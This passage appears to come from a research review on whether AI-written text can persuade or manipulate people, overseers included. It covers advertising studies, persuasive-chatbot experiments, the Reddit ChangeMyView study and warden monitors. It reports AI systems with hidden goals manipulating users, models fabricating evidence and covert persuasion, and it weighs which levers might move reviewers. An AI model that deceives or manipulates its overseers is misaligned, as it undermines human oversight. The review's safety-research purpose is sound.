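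Two-thirds of the estimates were not statistically different from zero. At the margin, advertising lost money for more than 80% of the brands. Earlier reviews of published studies had reported average elasticities above 0.15, several times higher than the average here. Shapiro and colleagues think that those reviews may suffer from publication bias, and that managers who rely on them may overestimate the effects of their advertising. Some managers may also fear that evidence of unprofitable advertising would hurt their careers.

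Shapiro and colleagues relied on quirks in how firms buy airtime rather than on a randomized experiment. Firms buy most airtime months in advance and in bulk, so the exact week and city in which an advertisement runs is partly accidental. The researchers controlled for seasons, regional differences and national trends, and checked their results by comparing neighbouring counties in different television markets. A set of experiments in the 1980s that randomized advertising across households found an average elasticity of 0.05 for established products, which is higher than Shapiro and colleagues' estimate but still small.

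Small effects are also hard to detect. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, examined 25 field experiments with large American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was over 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, a firm may be unable to tell a 50% loss on an advertisement from a 50% profit.

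Small effects of advertising on sales are hard to detect because customers' spending varies so much. Most people buy nothing in a given week and a few spend a great deal, so the standard deviation of sales per person is often ten times the mean. With that much variation, an experiment would need about 16 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% rise in average sales.

The same problem affects the search for very susceptible people. Suppose an advertisement made one customer in a thousand spend an extra ten times the average amount and did nothing to anyone else. Average sales would rise by 1%, and an experiment with a million customers would probably miss it. Finding no detectable effect in such an experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a few customers responded strongly. It does rule out an advertisement that took control of most people's spending,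 because an effect that large would show up in a sample of a few thousand.

### Deep canvassing, personality and targeting

In 2016, Broockman and Kalla published a field experiment on "deep canvassing", in which canvassers have longer and more personal conversations with voters at the door. The canvassers asked people about a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to connect it to the experiences of transgender people. Prejudice fell and was still lower months later. Support for a law against discrimination also rose, and the increase remained after people were exposed to opposing arguments.

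The deep-canvassing result is an exception, and the same two researchers treat it as one in their work on campaign contact. It shows that one conversation can produce a lasting change in an attitude that people might consider settled, and that the effect doesn't have to fade within a week. But this was an average shift among people who agreed to talk. The method also works by having listeners do most of the thinking, using memories and values they already have. This may be why the change lasts, but it may also limit what a canvasser can persuade someone of, since it would be harder to find a memory that leads a person toward a goal they find repugnant.

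In 2017, the psychologist Sandra Matz and colleagues reported field studies on Facebook suggesting that matching advertisements to personality could produce larger effects. The researchers used people's "likes" to infer whether they were outgoing or open to new experiences. Advertisements written to suit the audience's personality drew more clicks and purchases than mismatched ones.

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook had not randomly assigned people to advertisements. Its delivery system decides which members of an audience see each one, partly by predicting who will respond. People who saw the matching version may therefore have differed from those who saw the other version, which could explain part of the gain. Matz and colleagues replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results. The objection is strong, because a comparison without random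 assignment can't separate the effect of a message from differences between the people who see it. Even if matching caused the whole gain, the studies measured clicks and small purchases, so they can't show that personality data would help anyone change a person's goals.

Political microtargeting, in which a campaign sends different messages to narrow groups of voters, has similar limits. Coppock and colleagues estimated how much effects varied across combinations of advertisement, viewer's party and state. The standard deviation was 0.15 on the five-point favorability scale. An effect two standard deviations above the average would be about 0.35, or roughly 9 points on a 100-point scale. This is the best case for targeting by party and place, and it assumes that the campaign knows in advance which combinations work best. They did not test personality or interest in politics, because they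 had spent their budget on many short surveys.

Campaigns also lack data for targeting voters. Kalla and Broockman point out that most voters don't answer surveys, so a campaign can't learn their opinions the way the Oregon group did, and that only some states record voters' race. The targeting that worked relied on expensive experiments, and organizations mostly used it to decide whom to contact or avoid. Campaigns have rarely been able to write a separate message for each voter, but language models largely remove the expense of doing so.

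### Why the effects are small, and whether one reader would be protected

Researchers have proposed several reasons why political campaigns have minimal effects. Some concern how people's minds work and would also protect an overseer, but others depend on the conditions of an election and would not apply to someone alone with a message written for them.

Inattention may explain some of the small effects, since voters throw away leaflets and talk through advertisements, and many messages may never reach them. It can't be the whole explanation. The people in Working America's experiments had talked to a canvasser on their doorstep, and more than 90% of the people Coppock and colleagues showed a campaign advertisement later reported having seen one. Effects were small in both cases, which is some reassurance about a reader who gives full attention. But the contact was brief in both cases, and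 the average effects in Swayable's surveys, where people had just watched the advertisement, were well above Kalla and Broockman's estimate for real campaigns. Attention therefore probably makes some difference, and an overseer gives much more of it than a typical voter does.

One explanation for these small effects is that voters have heard both sides' arguments by the end of a campaign, so one more leaflet tells them little. An older version of this theory held that opposing campaigns each have large effects that cancel out. Kalla and Broockman's experiments rule that version out, because opponents can't aim their replies only at people randomly assigned to treatment. Competition alone doesn't eliminate the effects either, since the experiments found them in primaries and ballot measures, most of which were hard-fought. Competition seems to matter most when voters can also rely on a party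 label.

This protects a single reader only if someone else argues the other side. In a private conversation with an AI system, nobody does, and the system may also choose which facts the reader sees. An overseer could arrange for opposition, for instance by having a second reviewer or a rival system challenge each claim, but the protection would be lost whenever someone skipped that step.

Most Americans already prefer one party, and their opinions on issues increasingly match it, so few facts would lead them to switch. Settled views should also protect people from hijacking to some extent, since a person's main goals are at least as settled as their party preference. An overseer's verdict on a particular piece of work would be much less protected. Someone judging an unfamiliar computer program has no party label to rely on, and is more like a voter facing an obscure ballot measure.

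A message can also influence people through their strong values. The Oregon voters changed their vote because their view of the candidate had changed, while their views on abortion stayed the same. Their new view of the candidate was accurate, but a false claim that readers could not check might work the same way. To get an overseer to act against the overseer's own goals, a sender may only need to mislead them about which action serves those goals.

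The effects of early campaigning mostly disappeared before voters went to the polls. Deep canvassing shows that persuasive effects don't always fade, and Hewitt and colleagues note that there is little evidence on whether some messages last longer than others. Fading protects voters because months separate a spring advertisement from a November vote, but an overseer often decides at once. An organization could make reviewers wait before they approve anything important, but the delay would not help if the system could send another message just before they decide.

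## Controlled experiments with persuasive chatbots

Unlike a campaign leaflet, a chatbot can answer each reader's objections as they come up. To measure how much difference this makes, researchers have survey participants exchange typed messages with a language model instructed to argue for one side, usually with a control group. The average effect is often around 10 points on a 0–100 scale, several times the effect of the advertisements in Swayable's surveys.

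### AI against trained human persuaders

Ordinary members of the public are weak opponents for an AI system, so Hackenburg and colleagues also recruited much stronger persuaders. They ran a four-round persuasion tournament among 1,154 people and kept roughly the best tenth. They also hired 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations. All three groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers did not tell the people being persuaded whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

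| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift beyond the control chat (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
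| AI | Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | About 14 in the first two studies, 13 with the third included |

The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more checkable claims, but their 1-point gain in persuasion could have been due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each of the 318 human persuaders. The largest was 9.9 points, so even the best of them do not seem able to match the AI.

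The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The AI therefore seems to have won by writing more. If it had won by exploiting some weak spot in each reader, it should still have beaten the debaters with short messages.

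### How many opponents changed sides

Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24–34% in the human groups. Some of these people would have crossed the middle of the scale without any persuasion, since someone who answers 47 may answer 53 a quarter of an hour later for no particular reason. Selecting people for low first answers also biases the change upward, because some of them answered unusually low that time and will tend to answer higher the second time.

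A control group measures both kinds of drift. If 15% of opponents had ended in support after the neutral chat, for example, the AI's own contribution would be 33 points and that of the human groups 9 to 19. The difference between the AI and people was 16.5 points, with an interval from 12.9 to 20.1. This figure is more trustworthy because drift affects both equally, so it needs no such correction.

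Even a genuine 48% could come from all opponents shifting by the same amount, rather than from half of them reversing their views. If opponents were spread evenly between 0 and 50 and each moved up by 24 points, 48% would cross the midpoint. None would end above 74, and the firmest opponents would still be opposed.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes these systems persuasive. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and randomly varied the model, its training and its instructions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and changed people's views 41–52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model.

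| Change to the system | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
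| Giving the model information about the reader | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed mainly in post-training, the training that developers give a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. That difference affected persuasiveness by more than the 3.2-point gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The method of choosing among candidate replies matters most for the control claim because it is a small version of the search that the theorists worry about. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. But in the second study, the system compared fewer than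 a hundred drafts per conversation, over about seven turns, and its predictions were based on other people's brief conversations about politics. The gain shows that search helps, but it is little evidence of what a far larger search would find for one reader about whom much is known. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues regard the gain as a lower bound because the system only compared drafts written under the same instructions.

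The researchers estimated that combining every factor that increased persuasion would produce an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. The corresponding effects for the average condition in their experiments were 9.4 and 15.2 points.

It is less clear which kind of training works best. In *Levers*, training models to imitate successful conversations had no detectable effect. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse with written texts. Training on persuasive arguments increased persuasion by 0.30 SD, and further training on pairs of better and worse arguments added nothing. The study had only 835 participants in five groups, and texts by GPT-4 did no better than neutral ones.

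The small effect of personalization is surprising, given public worry about machines that know their readers. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave some models the reader's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and trained others on demographic and political details as well. No method gained more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. However, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reported a benefit. According to Dalmiere and colleagues, GPT-4 with personal information had 81% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. That increase would turn an even chance into about 64%, and the comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it does not isolate the effect of personalization.

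These experiments measure only what a questionnaire adds to a chatbot that can already respond to everything the person types, so they don't show that adapting to the reader is useless. A system that had worked with an overseer for months would know far more about that person than nine demographic facts.

### Checkable claims, true and false

Both large studies trace the AI's advantage to the number of fact-checkable claims it makes. In *Levers*, each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between conditions. In the contest with human persuaders, the unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed-down version about 12. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the number of claims, they found no detectable difference in persuasion between humans and AI.

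The extra claims were less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling one model to fabricate evidence made it slightly less accurate and no more persuasive.

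People mostly failed to notice false claims in the contest with human persuaders, where the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that the partner had lied. This counts against relying on the wariness that Sperber and Mercier describe, at least when people have only a few minutes and no easy way to check statistics about policy.

Overlapping teams ran both of these studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that claims are the general mechanism of persuasion. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used the same instruction to argue with information and found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. In their conversations, urging people to do something specific was associated with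 larger shifts in opinion, while citing sources and numbers was not. They did not randomly assign these strategies, so the chatbots may have made more calls to action when readers were receptive.

If chatbots persuade through the number of claims they make, the returns diminish quickly. Tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, was associated with a gain of about 4.2 points, or 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, moving the average reader by 50 points instead of 14 would take about 14 more doublings, or some 600,000 claims in one conversation. The extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that controlling people would require a mechanism other than the one researchers have found.

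### Policies, candidates and advertisements

Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with real advocacy videos of 30 to 60 seconds. On letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, a video raised support by 13.5 points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised support by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for a video, an estimate they adapted from an earlier experiment. The chatbots were therefore roughly one and a half to two times as persuasive as the videos.

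That advantage is much smaller than the gap between a 14-point effect for AI and the 0.8-point effect of a presidential advertisement. Much of that gap probably comes from the subject, since people change their minds more easily about tuition fees than about presidents.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people in the United States, Canada and Poland talked with a model that argued for a leading candidate in a national election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes more than 2,300 American participants who each exchanged three rounds of messages with a model instructed to stay respectful and factual. According to the website The Doctor Will See You Now, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one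 arguing for Donald Trump moved Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of advertisements in recent presidential elections, but less than a third of AI's effect on opinions about policy proposals. Party loyalty therefore limited the chatbot's effect on these voters, though less than it limits the effect of advertising.

### Signatures and donations

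Giving an opinion on a survey takes little effort, so researchers have also tested whether chatbots can get people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models talk with 14,779 British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates.

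Signing rose by 12.8 points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The second study compared eight persuasive strategies. The most effective, which let the model mix all the others, raised signing by 23.7 points. Arguing with information about the issue raised it least, by 16.2 points, although this was among the most effective ways of changing opinions.

The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across the 15 conditions of the first study, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Inferring effects on behaviour from the much larger body of research on attitudes is therefore risky. But 15 conditions are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, since the data fit a true correlation anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5.

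The effects on opinion came mainly from people who had not supported the petition, while the effects on signing came mainly from people who already had. So the models mostly got sympathetic people to do something they did not object to. This kind of mobilization is valuable to a campaign, but it is almost the opposite of hijacking. It could still matter when an overseer is already inclined to approve something and has not yet checked it.

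In the charity experiment, AI increased donations from a £1 bonus by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for Save the Children. The AI's advantage came partly from persuading more people to give and partly from larger donations among those who gave. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1, neither the canvassers nor the AI had any detectable effect on what they gave.

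### Individuals who move a long way

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) looked at the spread of responses as well as the average. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person a model that argued for or against it. In the first study, which used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed, average belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. Ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects.

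About 7% of people whose model argued for a conspiracy theory moved at least 40 points toward it, and 16% of those whose model argued against it moved at least that far away from it. One participant first rated their belief that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour at 49. The rating rose to 99 after GPT-4o presented fabricated evidence, then fell to 10 after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

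Text moved a real person from doubt to near-certainty here, which is closer to the control claim than anything in the campaign studies. But the participants had chosen theories they were undecided about, so the model didn't have to overcome a firm belief. The answer of 10 also suggests that the 99 was shallow, and that this person largely followed whoever had spoken last. Even a shallow belief would matter, though, if the person had to approve something between the two conversations.

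Costello and colleagues did not include a control group because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no average change after an unrelated chat. That is a reasonable basis for trusting the averages but a weaker one for trusting the 7% figure, because careless answers can produce large individual changes even when they cancel out on average.

The estimated gap between arguing for a theory and arguing against it was 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most persuadable. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, and frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. An overseer could easily both trust AI and use it often, so the results don't show whether overseers would be easier or harder to persuade than other people.

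When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by much less, 4.6 points, partly because it sometimes argued against the theories instead. It could still mislead by selecting true facts and leaving out context. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when asked to. GPT-5.2 mostly refused and lowered belief by 14 points, so this protection depends on each model's developer.

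### How long the effects last, and for whom

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36–42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. When Lin and colleagues contacted their participants again weeks later, about a third of the shift remained, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. In the longest follow-up, at a median of ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which Hackenburg and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. They decided on this follow-up after the main experiments, but the size of the decline leaves little doubt about its direction. A text is hard to call controlling if the effect of a single reading is about 2 points after ten months. Whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up is unknown.

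The participants had agreed to take part, were paid for their time, and had one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot about one issue at a time. Outside a survey, few people would spend fifteen minutes on policy statistics. Nature Asia notes that participants in the election study knew the AI would try to persuade them, so real campaigns might get different results. Researchers have run separate tests on people who encountered persuasive AI outside a paid study.

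These conditions probably make the experiments overestimate chatbots' effect on the public, but they are closer to the conditions an overseer works under. The bigger mismatch is that all the persuaders were strangers, while an overseer deals with the same system repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages from someone the reader knows can be unusually effective.

### Warnings and a second model

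A short warning seems to make people less susceptible to persuasion by chatbots. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that language models can sound confident while being wrong, may have been instructed to persuade, and may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the average attitude change by 48%, from about 8 points without it. Also telling people which side the model would argue for had no detectable additional effect, and participants' general trust in AI did not fall significantly. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

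The 48% may be an underestimate. The model usually argued against a participant's initial view, so some of the change in both groups was probably ordinary drift toward the middle, which a warning can't prevent. But some people who had just read that the AI might manipulate them may have been reluctant to admit it had changed their minds.

Telling readers that a machine wrote a message may help them less than telling them that there is a motive behind it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. General distrust of AI systems can also lead people to discount corrections. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased.

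*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that works during the conversation. In the experiment, 120 people made four decisions with an AI assistant: whom to hire, which files to let a coding assistant read and change, which business strategy to present, and where to invest. In two of the four, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting access to the user's entire home directory or selling a fund with a high fee. For half of the participants, a second model, the warden, read the conversation. When it suspected manipulation, it sent the user private advice, but it could not block anything.

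Without the warden, people made the choice the dishonest assistant promoted 65.4% of the time. Like the 48% of converted opponents, this is a raw rate, which includes people who would have picked the riskier strategy or the weaker candidate unaided. With the warden, the rate fell to 30.4%, and this comparison is reliable because people were randomly assigned. The warden helped least in hiring, where its 19-point effect could have been chance. It also made people 8.6 points less likely, on average, to follow honest assistants. In the investment task, for example, it sometimes treated an honest case for the fund with the best expected return as possible manipulation.

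These decisions are much closer to an overseer's work than opinions on the minimum wage are, so the 65.4% result deserves attention even though the study was small. Encouragingly, the warden was a weaker model than the one it monitored. In larger simulations, where language models also played the users, wardens much less capable than the adversary still cut the adversary's success by about 21 points. An adversary that tried to mislead both the user and the warden would be a harder test.

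## Persuasive AI tested in everyday use

Outside paid studies, people usually open a chatbot for help with something like an email or a recipe, so a persuader has to work with whatever they bring up.

### Eight weeks with a quietly persuasive chatbot

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under those conditions. He preregistered the study, which means that he put his plan on record in advance, and randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

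- **Stealth persuasion.** These people used a chatbot that Kalla had built for the experiment. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, it argued against the view the user had held at the start, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them.
- **Control.** These people used an unmodified chatbot.
- **Open persuasion.** These people used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

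Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

The open-persuasion group makes the small result much easier to interpret. Its effect of 0.36 SD is about 9 points on a 0–100 scale with an SD of 25, which is close to the usual result of a paid conversation. The participants were therefore about as persuadable as anyone else, so the small result can't be explained by unusual stubbornness or by a policy on which nobody changes their mind.

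The experiment was probably too small to distinguish an effect of 0.034 SD from zero. If the groups were equal, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two groups would have a standard error of about 0.04 SD. Reliably detecting a true effect of 0.034 SD would take about 13,600 people per group. Adjusting for people's initial opinions would help, but probably not enough. Even the simple comparison would still rule out effects above about 0.12 SD, a third of the open conversation's effect.

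### Why the quiet chatbot did so little

Kalla's stealth chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, so its average effect depends on how many users discussed the policy and how far the replies moved them. If those who discussed it moved as far as people in the open conversation did, and nobody else moved, an average of 0.034 SD would mean that about 9% of users had discussed it. If most users had discussed it, the arguments must have been weak, perhaps because a passing remark persuades less than a conversation devoted to the subject. Either explanation is reassuring about elections, but if the arguments were strong and rarely heard, they could still persuade someone who heard them every day.

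Secrecy probably did not weaken Kalla's chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people in the UK talked with a chatbot that argued for a political stance and had been instructed to hide its goal. Some participants saw a card quoting those instructions, including the stance and the method of persuasion. The card roughly halved the chatbot's effect, much as Orchinik and Rand's warning did, so secrecy should have helped Kalla's chatbot each time the policy came up.

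Fading may explain part of the gap, because the open conversation came after the ordinary use and its effect had less time to wear off. The effect of a quiet argument in the second week had more than a month to fade before the study ended.

### Whether people would choose to listen

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that persuasive AI poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Simon also thinks getting attention is harder than persuading, and the costs he cites support this. Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, once the price of reaching people is included. The saving is modest because the campaign still has to pay to reach people, even though the conversations are almost free.

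American campaigns have begun to use AI systems that hold text conversations with voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political said it had sent more than 3 million messages in the 2026 elections, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 messages. If each conversation moved a voter by 3.9 points, the effect Lin and colleagues' chatbot had on likely Trump voters, the average gain would be about 0.05 points per message sent. The rate of conversations per voter may be higher, because some people probably received several texts.

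The difficulty seems to be mostly in getting people to start a conversation. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues let paid participants stop after two turns, but the participants continued for about seven on average. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion relies on enforced exposure and ignores whether people consider such outreach legitimate. A voter who finds it illegitimate may never reply, or may think less of the campaign that sent it.

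Kalla's inference is sound for the situation he tested, but it has limits. A chatbot company already has an audience in its users. If a chatbot with 50 million voters among its users moved 1% of them on some issue, that would be 500,000 people. The experiment can neither establish nor rule out an effect of 1 point. Kalla's chatbot also waited for the policy to come up. One that steered conversations toward politics would have more chances to persuade, though its users might notice or leave.

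Commercial chatbots do not currently appear to be pushing voters in this way. Researchers at Princeton had people in five states with close Senate races send political questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. Before the November 2026 election, ChatGPT named a preferable candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to people who asked for voting advice, according to CITP Blog's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026). About a week after the vote, when the questions asked whom people should have voted for, it named one in 34 of 616. The share of its answers to such questions that cited an official source of voting information fell from 78% before the election to zero afterwards. These preliminary figures describe what ChatGPT wrote, not whether anyone's opinion changed. They also show that a chatbot's political behaviour can change within weeks, probably without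 most users noticing.

Kalla's argument assumes that people can easily stay away from the persuader, but some writers expect this protection to disappear as AI spreads. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a hostile AI could target a person's allies and social media as well as the person, who might be unable to avoid AI even if they tried. Nobody has tested this forecast.

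### The Reddit experiment

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted well over a thousand comments there written by language models. Some accounts posed as invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. In one version of the experiment, a second model estimated the original poster's age, gender, politics and other traits from their earlier posts, so that the comment could be tailored to them.

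*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract, reported that AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. The rate was about 18% when the AI had personal information about the reader and 17% when it didn't, compared with about 3% for people. Personal information therefore added almost nothing, as in most of the chatbot experiments. Gülen (2025), in *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI’s quiet power to persuade*, was among the journalists who presented the result as evidence that AI could shape opinions without anyone realizing it.

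Nobody on the forum had consented to the experiment, and the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. The moderators complained to the university and made the experiment public in April 2025. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers, whose names have never become public, agreed not to publish. They did so because of how they had obtained the data, not because of an error in the findings, though no journal has reviewed the findings. Reddit later let the moderators release the AI comments, and other researchers examined how the accounts used identity and claims of authority in *How Far Did They Go?* (2026).

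The comparison with human commenters is weaker than it looks. The 3% comes from whatever comments ordinary users chose to write, many of them presumably short or careless, rather than from people assigned to argue as well as they could. A delta is also a small public courtesy that doesn't show how far someone's opinion moved or whether the change lasted. And a false story from a supposed rape survivor may persuade readers because they trust the person, so its success is little evidence that the model argues well.

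The Reddit result is consistent with the exposure argument. The posters had asked for opposing views, so the AI accounts didn't have to win their attention. Kalla's stealth chatbot had almost no persuasive effect on its users, who wanted something else from it.

### Influence operations and the missing evidence

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) asks why a technology that out-argues champion debaters has had so little visible effect outside the laboratory. He reasons that people should see it working, since every campaign and intelligence agency can obtain it, but he thinks they don't. He also thinks the answer matters beyond politics, because persuasion is one of the few tasks without a clear right answer where researchers can compare test results with real life. A poor match would be a reason to doubt that AI systems that excel at checkable tasks will do equally well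 at vaguer ones.

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted close to 300 AI-generated advertisements by the last weekend before the American elections of November 2026, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. Foreign governments also ran covert campaigns, increasingly with AI. The table shows what researchers and companies could count.

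| Activity | Who counted | What they counted | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated election advertisements | Wesleyan Media Project | Over $187 million spent, up from about $50,000 in 2024 | Spending |
| Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation | Alethea, a threat intelligence firm | More than 50 fake accounts and 150,000 posts on X, boosted by over 1,000 bots | Output |
| Iran-linked campaign | OpenAI | About 100 articles under invented names since July 2025, mostly on US–Iran relations | Output |
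| Three China-linked groups of accounts on X | Graphika, a network analysis firm | Attention mostly from within the groups' own circles | Reach |

None of these figures measures an effect on anyone's opinion. Graphika's finding comes closest, because if hardly any real users saw the China-linked posts, the posts can't have persuaded many people. That conclusion doesn't require a control group, but it can't be drawn from a count of posts or dollars alone.

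The election results are much weaker evidence. The Texas Democrat James Talarico won despite an AI-generated advertisement that showed him defacing a Bible with a crayon, but nobody knows what his margin would have been without it. The Democrats' victory also matched many polls, which proves little because any earlier persuasion would have changed the polls too.

Effects of the likely size would be hard to detect even in a randomized experiment. In a closely divided electorate, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point change in vote choice, unless they had good information about how people would otherwise vote. Covert foreign campaigns are harder to study because nobody randomizes who sees them. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher, told CNA that researchers depend on social media companies for data and that falsehoods in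 private messaging apps are far harder to track. The operations that investigators know about may also be the clumsier ones.

Tadepalli is right that there is no sign of AI moving the public on a massive scale, and a shift of 10 or 20 points across an electorate would be hard to miss. But the absence of evidence means very little for effects of a point or less, because nobody was in a position to detect them. It also means little for attempts to influence one official or one engineer, which would not show up in a poll and which the target might never report.

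### A person who has to read the system's output

Overseers lack most of the protection that Kalla describes. Users of his stealth chatbot saw its arguments only when one policy came up, but when a reviewer reads an AI system's account of its own work, every account covers the subject the system might mislead them about. The 0.36 SD effect of the open conversation is therefore a better starting point for thinking about overseers than the 0.034 SD effect of the stealth chatbot.

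It is only a starting point, because a reviewer can often run the program or check the calculation, and should then be harder to persuade than someone giving an opinion on economic policy. Reviewers may also know that the system could be trying to influence them, though knowing this only halved persuasion in the disclosure experiment.

An organization can restore some of the protection by having reviewers inspect the result and record a provisional verdict before they read the system's explanation. The explanation could still change their minds, but the organization would have a record of which verdicts changed, and a second reviewer could look at those cases without seeing the explanation. This would not help where the work is itself a piece of writing, such as a risk assessment or a legal opinion, because the reviewer would have to read the system's words to judge them.

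## Phishing and fraud as measured rates of deception

Phishing means sending a message that poses as a legitimate one to get the reader to do something harmful, such as typing a password into a fake website. It provides unusually clean evidence about what text can do to a reader, because each trial has one text, one reader and one definite action, and a computer records whether the action happened. Many organizations also send harmless imitations to their own staff as an exercise, so researchers have data on tens of thousands of people doing their ordinary jobs.

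### What each rate counts

A phishing message has to reach the inbox, and then the recipient has to open it, click, and hand over a password or run a file. The attacker still has to turn that access into money. Some attempts fail at each step, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless we know which step it measures.

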